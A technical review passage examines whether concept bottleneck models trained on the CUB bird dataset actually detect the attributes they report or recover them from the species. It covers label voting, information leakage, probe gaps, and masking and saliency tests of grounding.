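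Testing on new photographs doesn't rule out that a model identifies the species and recalls its attribute list, because the test photographs get their labels from the same lists. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) object in *SUB* that Koh and colleagues tested the original CBM only on species it had been trained on, so the results can't separate a model that recognizes concepts from one that has memorized each species' list. Their own test uses generated images, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, for which a CBM still reported a blue crown.

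Another way to check for a lookup is to train a model on one set of labels and test it on the other. Saralajew and colleagues did this for a jointly trained CBM and a CEM. The last two rows of the table give the results expected without any model that detects concepts, based on the agreement rate and the estimates above.

| | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
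| CBM trained on class-level labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CEM trained on class-level labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CBM trained on image-level labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM trained on image-level labels | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| Copying the list of the correct species | 100% | about 82% |
| Always answering "absent" | about 80% | about 75% |

The score of the CBM trained on class-level labels falls by more than 13 points, to 81.1%, when the test labels describe the individual photograph. Copying the species' list would achieve almost exactly the same score, so the result gives no sign that the model detects anything about an individual bird beyond what that list contains. It doesn't prove that the model is only copying the list, because some of the workers' answers are mistakes that no model could predict.

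Models trained on one set of labels score 80–84% on the other, but always predicting "absent" scores only four to six points lower, as the last row of the table shows. This weakens Saralajew and colleagues' argument that, given the models' scores, the two sets must describe the same underlying properties.

In the same study, the CEM's 112 predicted values, after rounding, differed from the nearest species list in 3.9 places on average. The workers' answers differ from the list of the bird's own species in about 20 places. The CEM thus describes almost every bird as a typical member of some species, which is what training on these labels rewards. The nearest list belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs.

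Saralajew and colleagues go further and argue that a model that reported only what each photograph shows would agree with the class-level labels at most 82% of the time, so a model can score much higher only by relying on cues to the species. This is somewhat overstated, because it treats the workers' answers as the truth. Where a worker confused the belly with the breast and the vote corrected the mistake, a model that describes the bird accurately will agree with the class-level label. The real ceiling is therefore probably above 82%, but measuring it would take better labels for each photograph. Even so, a model that scores 97% disagrees with the class-level labels on only three or four attributes per photograph. Those few disagreements would have to include every difference due to hidden parts, females and young birds, as well as all of the model's own mistakes.

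### What happens to the black terns

Voting makes CBMs better at naming species. Shin and colleagues compared models with and without it on CUB and found a large improvement in task performance, which was clearest when they corrected the models' concepts. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that voting helps because variation within classes makes similar classes harder to tell apart. They created 100 classes in pairs, with the two classes in each pair differing in only two of 100 concepts. They then reversed concept values at random, so that members of a class no longer all had the same description. The more values they reversed, the more often the model confused the classes. Many CUB species are similarly close to one another, and voting removes all label variation within each species.

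Birds that don't look like most of their species get wrong labels. Shin and colleagues use the black tern as an example. Most of CUB's black tern photographs show birds with black underparts, but some show the white underparts that the species has outside the breeding season. After the vote, every photograph of the species has the label "black underparts".

A CBM trained on these labels tends to predict black underparts even for a black tern with a white belly, and this false prediction helps it identify the species. If the concept predictor correctly outputs white, the label predictor's input doesn't match a black tern, and the model may predict another species. Shin and colleagues found that when a person edits the predicted concepts for these minority birds, changing the underparts label to black can reduce classification errors, while changing it to the true color does not.

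To classify a tern with a white belly correctly, the model therefore has to report that the belly is black. Average concept accuracy doesn't expose this error, because the test label is also "black" and the false report is counted as correct. Shin and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a single species and don't estimate how many birds in CUB it affects. The agreement figures can't be used to estimate that number either, because they mix birds that really differ from their species' label with hidden parts and careless answers.

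Shin and colleagues are more concerned about what the same processing would do to data about people. Their example is a model that predicts a person's occupation from a photograph, with race as one of its concepts. If most physicians in the training data are white, majority voting would label all of them as white, and the model might classify an Asian person as a physician only by first predicting that the person is white. They concede the example is somewhat exaggerated.

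## How much of the reported accuracy do the labelled attributes explain?

Suppose someone describes a bird by answering yes or no to each of the 112 CUB concepts, and a computer predicts the species from these answers alone. The computer's accuracy is a rough measure of how much the concepts reveal about the species. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) that relies only on the same concepts should be about as accurate.

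Saralajew and colleagues ran this test with the image-level labels as the answers. Their best classifier identified the correct species in 37.5% of the test photographs, which they call the concept-only reference accuracy. Widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%, so the labels alone account for only about half of their accuracy.

### Naming birds from the labels alone

Saralajew and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier, in case one was too simple to make full use of the labels. Logistic regression adds up weighted labels, as the label predictor of most CBMs does. The other two, a neural network with two layers of 256 units and a method that combines many small decision trees, can also learn from combinations of labels. The neural network did best. With the "not visible" answers removed, it reached 37.5%, against 36.0% for the trees and 32.5% for logistic regression. Such small differences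 suggest that a better classifier wouldn't close a gap of more than 30 points. Random guessing would be right only 0.5% of the time, though, so the labels still carry a good deal of information about the species.

When the team kept only the answers that workers had rated "definitely", accuracy dropped to about 25%. Workers who chose "probably" or "guessing" evidently reported something useful about the bird, so discarding their answers removes more information than noise.

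The team left out the class-level labels, since a classifier could score 100% on them just by matching each list to its species.

### Why 37.5% is not an upper limit

Each image-level label is one worker's answer and may be wrong. A CBM learns from thousands of these answers, so its score for "white belly" approaches the share of workers who would tick white for a bird that looks like the one pictured. That share can be more informative about the species than any single answer.

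Suppose workers tick "white belly" for 80% of the photographs of one species and 40% of those of another with a slightly darker belly. Someone choosing between the two species from a single worker's answer will be right 70% of the time. A network that gives the paler belly a score of 0.8 and the darker one 0.4 can tell the species apart every time from the shade of the belly, which the yes-or-no label doesn't record.

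Such a gain would be legitimate, but the accuracy would look the same if the network recognized the species by its head and adjusted the belly score to match. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of an approximate range, though they don't say how wide the range is. An accuracy of 70% is a good reason to look for other sources of information, but it doesn't prove that a model ignores the evidence for its concepts.

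### How concept scores can carry the class

The best-known of these other sources is leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain it with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts are useless for this task. In joint training, however, the concept predictor can learn to make one score slightly higher than the other, depending on which animal it recognizes. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

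| | fur | tail | fur − tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

If the label predictor multiplies the difference by 200, it gets +4 for a cat and −4 for a dog. The usual conversion, 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), then gives the right animal a probability of 98%. Concept accuracy is still perfect, because all four scores round to "present".

Using this code reduces the training loss. Lowering one score from 0.92 to 0.90 raises the concept loss by about 0.02, while the class loss falls from 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess, to 0.02. Even if the two losses have equal weight, the decrease is about 30 times the increase.

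A person reading the scores can tell that the animal has fur and a tail, but not why the model predicted "dog". If the person then corrects the fur score to 1, because the dog does have fur, the difference becomes +0.08 and the model predicts "cat" with near certainty.

Researchers first noticed leakage in jointly trained models, but it also occurs when the concept predictor is trained separately, which they had expected to prevent it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by training a concept predictor on photographs of handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to determine from these two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The team had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and the second network should have been right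 half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

Training did not reward the concept predictor for separating odd digits from even ones. Its probabilities leaked information because they depend on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A digit that looks somewhat like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, so the score preserves some information about the image's overall appearance that the second network could use.

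Leakage gets worse when the concepts omit information the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts was right 75% of the time. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts was right more than 90% of the time, because its two scores also carried information about the third number.

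### Why rounding the scores is not enough

If the extra information is in the decimals, rounding every score to 0 or 1 should remove it. Havasi and colleagues write that hard CBMs avoid leakage for this reason. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) takes the same view and supports it with artificial data in which the concept carries no information about the class. A classifier given soft scores was right 86% of the time, and rounding the scores reduced this to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

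Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a second dataset in which one class consists of cases where the concept is ambiguous, so uncertainty about the concept is evidence for that class. Rounded scores gave 52% accuracy. The team then ran the concept predictor many times with some of its units randomly switched off, rounded each result and averaged them, which raised accuracy to 95%. On the dataset with the useless concept, the accuracy of this method stayed at 50%.

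Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident about hard scores. They invented up to 100 meaningless concepts by dividing the digit images at random, and tested how well these predicted whether a digit was odd or even. With 100 concepts, even the hard (rounded) scores gave 78% accuracy, against 92% for soft scores. A long enough list of yes-or-no values can describe an image quite well, whatever the values are called.

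With class-level labels on CUB, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) can recognize the species, look up its attributes, and use them to encode the species, even if each attribute value is only 0 or 1. Eight binary attributes have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own code, and a CBM for CUB has 112 attributes.

Standard definitions of leakage miss this case. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual one: a concept leaks information about the task if

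I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the concept's label, Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept and Y is the class. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If all 200 species are equally common, the uncertainty about the species is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The 112 class-level labels together remove all of it, so no set of scores can tell more about the species than the labels do. Applied to the whole list, the definition therefore finds no leakage, however the model arrived at its scores.

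The same thing happens with Havasi and colleagues' score for how complete a set of concepts is. They divide the information that the concepts give about the class by the information that the concepts and the image give together. The result is 1, the maximum, for class-level CUB labels. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this version of CUB as complete by construction, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. The first description fits the class-level labels, which identify every species, and the second fits the labels that workers gave to single photographs, which do not.

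Mutual information is also hard to estimate when a representation consists of many continuous numbers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tests estimates against artificial data in which the researcher sets how much information reaches the class without going through the concepts. Park tests for leakage indirectly, by scrambling the concepts and checking whether accuracy falls to chance, as it should if a model uses what its concepts mean. Park's own model passed, while a model with continuous concept scores from a vision-language model (VLM) leaked strongly. Park ran these tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday images, and not on CUB.

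### Three gaps in CEMs and CBMs

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the missing half of the accuracy in trained CUB models. Their tool is a probe, a simple classifier that tries to name the species from one part of a finished model. They froze each model and fitted logistic regression to its concept scores, then to the same scores after rounding, and for the CEM also to its embeddings. Comparing the results gives three gaps:

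- bypass gap = the model's task accuracy − accuracy of the probe on its concept scores
- encoding gap = accuracy of the probe on the concept scores − accuracy of the probe on the rounded scores
- embedding gap = accuracy of the probe on the embeddings − accuracy of the probe on the concept scores

A large bypass gap means that a person can't reconstruct the model's decisions from the displayed scores. The encoding gap measures how much species information the scores' decimals contain, and the embedding gap measures how much the CEM's vectors contain beyond the scores. The table gives averages over three training runs, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points.

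| | Task accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, image-level labels | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| CBM, image-level labels | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| CEM, class-level labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| CBM, class-level labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |

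The CEM clearly uses information that its scores don't show. With image-level labels, the scores support 52% accuracy, but the model reaches 67.5%. A logistic regression probe on the embeddings recovers all of that difference, so the extra information is in the embeddings and logistic regression is strong enough to find it. This fits the design, since a CEM's label predictor receives the full vectors and a user sees only the scores.

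The CBM's bypass gaps need a different explanation, because its label predictor receives only the concept scores and information cannot reach it by another route. Saralajew and colleagues concede that part of the gap may arise because the label predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe used finished scores. The gap of 3.6 points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass.

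With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points for the CEM and 0.6 for the CBM, so the decimals hold little extra information about the species. This is not necessarily reassuring, because the species can still be identified from the rounded scores alone for about 69% of photographs. The zeros and ones now contain the species information, which is possible because every species has its own list of attributes.

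The rows for image-level labels allow a rough accounting, because the reference of 37.5% comes from the same kind of label. The CEM exceeds the reference by 30 points. About 15 of these come from outside the scores and 13 from the decimals, and its rounded scores are only one point above the reference. For the CBM the excess is 21 points, of which the bypass gap accounts for one and the decimals for five. The other 15 or so are present even in the rounded scores. (The probes are linear, so the fairer comparison may be with the 32.5% of logistic regression, which would add about five points to this last part for both models.)

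Those 15 points are hard to interpret. The CBM's score for an attribute reflects many workers' answers, so rounding it in effect gives the answer most workers would give about such a bird, which is less noisy than one worker's answer. The CBM may also have recognized the species and filled in its usual attributes. Concept accuracy can't separate these explanations, since the CBM and the CEM both score about 80% on image-level labels, but the species accuracy from their rounded scores differs by 13 points.

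### Which design choices let species information in?

The probes measure how much species information a model's scores contain. Saralajew and colleagues built one simple concept model and changed its parts in turn to find out how that information gets into the scores.

The model computes a vector for each concept at many positions in the photograph. It compares each vector with a learned vector for that concept, using the cosine of the angle between them, and takes the best match anywhere in the photograph as the concept's score:

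sᵢ = the maximum over all positions of cos(zᵢ, pᵢ),

where zᵢ is the vector at a position and pᵢ is the learned vector for concept i. In most versions the model trains on the class-level concept labels alone and never sees a species name. A linear probe then tries to name the species from the finished scores, so no version can bypass its concepts.

Changing how much of the photograph each vector depends on mattered most. With ResNet50, a standard image network, every vector can depend on most of the image. The alternative, BagNet, limits each vector to a square 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the largest square covers about 2% of the image.

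| Network | Concept vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
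| ResNet50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Species accuracy falls from 72% to 43% when the model uses squares of 33 pixels instead of the whole image, with the same labels and training goal. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from context beyond a local patch. A score for wing color, for example, could then depend on the background or the shape of the head.

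But some of that context is legitimate evidence. A 33-pixel square can't show a bird's size or overall shape, and it may not fit a whole wing pattern. Concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy, and at 9 pixels it is below the roughly 80% that a model would get on class-level labels by always answering "absent". At that size the model is also failing to detect concepts, so its 16% species accuracy doesn't show how well a model could identify species if it did detect them.

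Joint training makes the concept scores better at separating species but worse at matching the concept labels. When the 33-pixel model is also trained to predict the species, the probe's accuracy rises from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy falls from 90% to 71%. The chance that a present concept scores higher than an absent one falls less, from 83% to 72%. Part of the drop in concept accuracy therefore comes from scores that end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

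Koh and colleagues found no such conflict, since their joint CBM had the lowest concept error of the three they trained. This may be because their network saw the whole bird. With class-level labels, a network that can recognize the species also gets the concepts right, so the two goals are compatible. They can conflict when a network sees only small patches.

Using one shared vector for all concepts, as standard CBMs do, lowered both accuracies in this model. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the cosine score. A single vector can't point toward both "black wing" and "striped wing" unless the model makes those concepts nearly identical, so the scores only work with separate vectors.

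The cosine itself was another design choice that they suspected of affecting species information. A standard CBM multiplies the image's vector by a weight vector for each concept, so the score depends on the lengths of both vectors as well as on the angle between them:

score = ‖w‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ.

A long image vector can push many scores to their extremes together, whatever the image shows. In a separate experiment, the product of the two vectors' lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths cut task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. But the CBM in that experiment was much weaker than the ones in the main comparison, and every model in the table above uses the cosine, so the effect on a good CBM is unknown.

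Saralajew and colleagues describe the 33-pixel model with separate vectors and concept-only training as the end point of the series, and note that its 43% is close to the reference of 37.5%. The agreement is loose, partly because the 43% comes from class-level labels and the reference from image-level ones. When the same model was trained on image-level labels, the probe reached only 25%. The model's concept mistakes also lower its species accuracy, but it often finds the "evidence" for one part of the bird on another part, which raises species accuracy, so the two effects could cancel out.

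The authors note that they didn't test every combination of choices, so they can't tell how the choices interact. They also note that ResNet50 and BagNet may differ in more than the area each vector depends on, and that all the results come from the 112 processed concepts of one dataset. The results support the claim that context and joint training add species information to concept scores, but the drop from 72% to 43% is not an exact measure of how much context contributes to a published CBM.

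### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on CEMs, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. In practice, nobody can list and label every concept that a task requires, so a model that uses only the labeled concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will want it. To be useful when the labels are incomplete, a concept model has to give the label predictor some information beyond the labeled concepts.

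Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 attribute groups in CUB, chosen at random, which left 22 concepts with class-level labels. An independently trained concept bottleneck model (CBM), the design with the least leakage, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM, which also passes 500 unnamed and unlabelled values to the label predictor, reached 73.3%.

The label predictor may learn to rely only on the extra values, which would make the concepts irrelevant. The paper therefore calls leakage benign only if it meets two conditions. First, the extra values should supply the information about the species that is in the photograph but missing from the labelled concepts. Second, the information about each concept should be in the value that a person changes during an intervention, so that changing it has the right effect.

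Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this with an additional term in the training loss. Writing r(x) for the extra values, the term is

T(f(c, r(x)), y),

the loss on the species when the true labels c replace the model's own concept predictions. The label predictor thus learns to work with correct concepts, as in independent training, and r(x) learns to supply what they lack. Without this term, the hybrid model's accuracy didn't improve when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts. With it, accuracy improved, and the model remained better than the independent CBM throughout.

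The hybrid model also did well on the usual measures of interpretability. It ranked present concepts above absent ones about as reliably as the independent CBM did (93.7% against 93.9%). Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models, and found that 4.3 of the five matched on average. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0.

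This answers the claim that leakage always ruins a concept model, but it is less convincing as evidence that the leaky model can be understood through its concepts. The hybrid is 26 points more accurate than the independent CBM, and that advantage must come from information the 22 concepts don't express. Many small weights on 500 unnamed values can determine a prediction even if the five largest weights all belong to concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate.

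The concept scores and corrections in these experiments use class-level labels, so a model can do well on both by recognizing the species. The independent CBM, with 22 class-level concepts, is ten points above the 37.5% accuracy that all 112 image-level labels support. A design that minimizes leakage in the usual sense can still benefit from the species information built into its labels.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be benign, and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. A hybrid model makes this easier in principle, since a researcher can see how much accuracy depends on the unnamed part. Havasi and colleagues had proposed a similar side channel for hard CBMs, which researchers can leave out when a prediction must rest on the named concepts alone. They can't remove leakage within the concept scores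 this way, and adding an unnamed part doesn't guarantee that the scores are free of leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their CBM an unlabeled unit for the missing third number, the unit didn't reliably learn that number, and the scores for the other two concepts still carried information about it.

### Exchanging parts between models

If a concept predictor and a label predictor have developed a private code, such as small differences between "fur" and "tail", a label predictor from another model shouldn't be able to decode it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this on CUB in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five joint CBMs on the class-level labels, with different random starting values, and paired each model's concept predictor with the label predictors of the other four.

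The exchange barely changed average task accuracy, which was 70.7% with the original pairs and 70.2% with the new ones. The concept predictors matched the labels for 95.7% of image-concept pairs, and all 112 concepts passed the paper's reliability test. The label predictors fell to chance accuracy when the concepts were shuffled, so they depend on which concepts are present, not just how many. The paper concludes that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

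A second experiment showed that the test can detect a private code. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez generated simple pictures of colored shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and gradually reduced the weight λ of the concept labels in joint training.

| Weight of the concept labels | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, exchanged pairs | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
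| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, each model still classified almost every picture correctly, but its concepts agreed with the labels no better than chance. Models with exchanged parts did no better than guessing among five classes. Training one concept predictor with five label predictors at once reduced the problem, raising the accuracy of models with exchanged parts from 26% to 49% at a weight of 0.1.

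The CUB result is therefore good evidence against private codes in models trained with strong concept supervision. It does little to show whether the concept scores describe the bird in the photograph, because class-level labels give every model the same attribute list for each species. If all five concept predictors recognised the species and output its listed attributes, any label predictor could use their scores, and exchanging predictors between models would not lower accuracy.

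In the same study, label predictors given the true class-level labels instead of predicted concepts named the right species 99.5% of the time. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on image-level labels for the same 112 concepts reached 37.5%. How much of a CBM's accuracy the attributes can explain therefore depends almost entirely on which version of the labels we use. The class-level labels could explain all of it, but only because they identify the species.

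Swapping parts between models trained on image-level labels would be a harder test because those models have no fixed list of attributes to reproduce for each species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez didn't try this, and they varied the weight of the concept labels only on the colored shapes.

Concept predictors that agree closely on average can still differ widely in single cases. For a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, an all-black bird, the five predictors agreed that the wings were black, but their probabilities for gray legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species, and the disagreement over leg color contributed much of the uncertainty about the species. A user who checked the prediction for gray legs would have got a different answer depending on which of the five training runs they used.

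## Do the concept predictions follow what is visible in the image?

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the visible evidence a person would use for that concept. The score for "white belly", for example, should depend on the belly. Leakage probes can't test this, because they don't show which part of the photograph a score came from.

Researchers test whether a concept score is grounded in the image by tracing the score to a region of the photograph, hiding the part that the concept names, or changing one attribute of the bird. Tracing shows where the evidence came from, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly. Hiding a part shows whether the score depends on it, though altering the picture can also change the score for other reasons. Changing an attribute comes closest to testing what a user wants to know, such as whether the model would report a yellow crown on a species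 whose crown is normally blue, but it requires pictures of birds that don't exist.

### Tracing a score to a place in the photograph

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for CUB models, which shade each pixel by how strongly it affects a chosen output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, in both a jointly and an independently trained CBM. For "leg color", none of the three mapping methods highlighted the leg, even though the models had predicted the concept correctly. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, similarly report that CBMs predicted the length of a sparrow's bill without needing to see the bill.

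These are single examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how often a concept's map peaks near the body part that the concept describes. For every concept present in a photograph, they drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's peak. The concept passed if the box contained the part's position as marked in CUB. Their concept trustworthiness score is the share of photographs that pass, averaged over all concepts that describe a body part.

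They tested CBMs built on eight different image networks, and the scores ranged from 11.7% to 26.2%. The CBM with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest score. The study doesn't report a chance level. These networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, and a 90-pixel box covers 16% of such an image, so a randomly placed box would do about as well as some of these CBMs.

A low score could still result from a flaw in the mapping method, and Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that a high score isn't conclusive either. In a deep network, the values stored for one location can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a peak on the belly doesn't prove that the concept prediction depends on the belly.

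Saralajew and colleagues avoided both problems by testing their patch model, in which each concept score comes from a single square of 33 by 33 pixels. They measured the distance d, in pixels, from the center of that square to the marked part, and calculated the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK):

PCK(α) = share of image-concept pairs with d / 224 < α.

With α = 0.15, the square must lie within about 34 pixels of the part. The test covers only concepts that were present and that the model predicted, and only where the part was visible and the worker answered "probably" or "definitely".

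| Part that the concept names | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are no better than picking a point at random. The 0.80 for head concepts is high, but a model that used the head for every concept would also do well on these. The body and wing results suggest that the model trained on class-level labels often uses the head for other concepts too.

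### Why the head stands in for the belly

The invented species has 36 black-bellied males and 24 white-bellied females, and the class-level label is "black belly" for all 60 photographs. If both sexes have the same beak, a detector for the beak matches this label in all 60 photographs, while a detector for black bellies matches it in 36. Training favors whichever patch best predicts the label, which here is the beak.

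The same beak also predicts the species' labels for wings, tail and legs, including in photographs that don't show those parts. Saralajew and colleagues' explanation is that the head is very informative about the species, so a model can use it to predict every concept on the species' list.

Image-level labels reverse the advantage. If the workers make no mistakes, the belly now agrees with the label in all 60 photographs and the beak in only 36. In the experiment, the ratio of the head result to the body result fell from 4.4 to 1.3 when the model trained on image-level labels.

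This helps but does not solve the problem. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description, such as a black wing and a black tail, and checked whether the peak for one lay closer to its own part than to the other. The model passed 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, where chance is 50%. Workers' wrong answers and the small size of tails and legs probably limit the gain.

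The figures apply only to the patch model. Ordinary CBMs and CEMs combine information from the whole image, so their scores can't be traced to a patch in this way. They could use the head as a substitute at least as easily, because they aren't limited to one small area at a time.

### Hiding the part

We can test any model by removing part of the image. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% before they removed the bird's whole head and 82.7% after. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed a bird's bill, and their model still predicted the bill's color, length and shape with high confidence. When they removed the head, it still predicted two of the three with high confidence.

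Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran this test on many CUB photographs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. They measured how much a concept's score changed when they blacked out the part the concept names, and then when they blacked out unrelated parts. A score grounded in the named part should change only in the first case.

| Model and images | Average change, named part hidden | Average change, other part hidden |
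|---|---|---|
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM, CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM, CUB | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| CBM, simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

(A label-free CBM takes its concepts from a language model instead of from human labels, and a ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution.)

The average change on CUB includes absent concepts, whose scores should stay near zero when the part disappears. Only about 20% of class-level labels are "present", so even a perfectly grounded model would show an average change of about 0.2. The comparison between the columns is much stronger evidence than the size of the changes. For all four models on CUB, it made almost no difference whether the mask covered the right part or a wrong one.

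The last row shows that the test can detect grounding. In those images, each of several positions holds either a triangle or a square, and the shape in one position gives no information about the others. Hiding the right shape had ten times the effect of hiding a wrong one.

Raman and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on the mask's color. When they enlarged the mask over the tail, confident predictions about tail color and shape still changed little. They conclude that the models infer the tail from the rest of the bird. Training on class-level labels encourages this, because the labels include tail attributes even when the tail is hidden.

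They also recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as ways to reduce the problem, but their masking results barely support this. On CUB, both models' scores barely change under any mask. On the simple shapes, hiding a wrong shape changed a CEM's scores by 0.355, almost as much as hiding the right shape did (0.380). Hiding a wrong shape changed the CBM's scores by only 0.052.

Saralajew and colleagues repeated the test using only concepts that were present, so that absent concepts could not dilute the result, and blurred the part instead of blacking it out. The CEM's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was 0.017 larger than when they blurred a random area, and 0.003 larger than when they blurred an unrelated part.

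Yet the same blurring changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. A user would see a new species beside practically the same list of concepts, because the species prediction also depends on the CEM's vectors. The study reports these changes only for blurring the named part, so we can't tell how many would also have occurred with a blur of the same size elsewhere in the image.

The patch model's scores fell much more, by 0.437 on average, but they run from −1 to 1, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Most of the fall came from head concepts, whose scores dropped by 0.755 when the head was blurred. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts that name them by only 0.135. The scores do depend on what is visible in the image, but for many concepts they depend on the wrong part. The team did not run the blurring test on an ordinary CBM.

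### Concepts that occur together

A model can correctly predict the attributes of a hidden tail because a bird's attributes are correlated. Heidemann and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of the 112 CUB concepts. They found that blue foreheads tend to occur with blue crowns, and yellow bellies with yellow breasts.

Raman and colleagues worked out how far a model can get with such relationships alone. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and uses them as clues to another, such as "white tail". There are s clues. When a clue occurs, it gives the right answer about the tail with a probability of at least 1 − α, and each clue occurs in at least a share β of the photographs. Then a predictor that uses only the clues can have an error rate of at most

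α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that no clue occurs. With ten clues that are each 95% reliable and occur in 30% of photographs, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The model would predict tails with about 92% accuracy without using any pixels from the tail. The calculation assumes the clues are independent, which they aren't on CUB, so it is only a rough guide to real birds.

To see what a network learns in this situation, Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of six solid shapes and controlled which shapes appeared together. In one training set, each picture contained either both a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) or neither. They tested the network on pictures in which the two shapes appeared independently. It recognized the torus with 99.5% accuracy but the icosphere with only 43.1%, because it had learned the easier shape and used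 it to predict the icosphere. A test set with the same correlation as the training set would not have revealed the problem.

Other pairs also affected shapes outside the pair. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy fell to 45.1% for cubes and 80.7% for cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape brought accuracy for cylinders back to about 99% but did not help with cubes.

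With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere dropped only once the correlation reached about 0.9. In CUB, only 119 of the roughly 5,100 concept pairs that the team could test had a correlation above 0.6, but for these pairs, the model was less accurate on birds that had just one of the two concepts than on birds that had both or neither.

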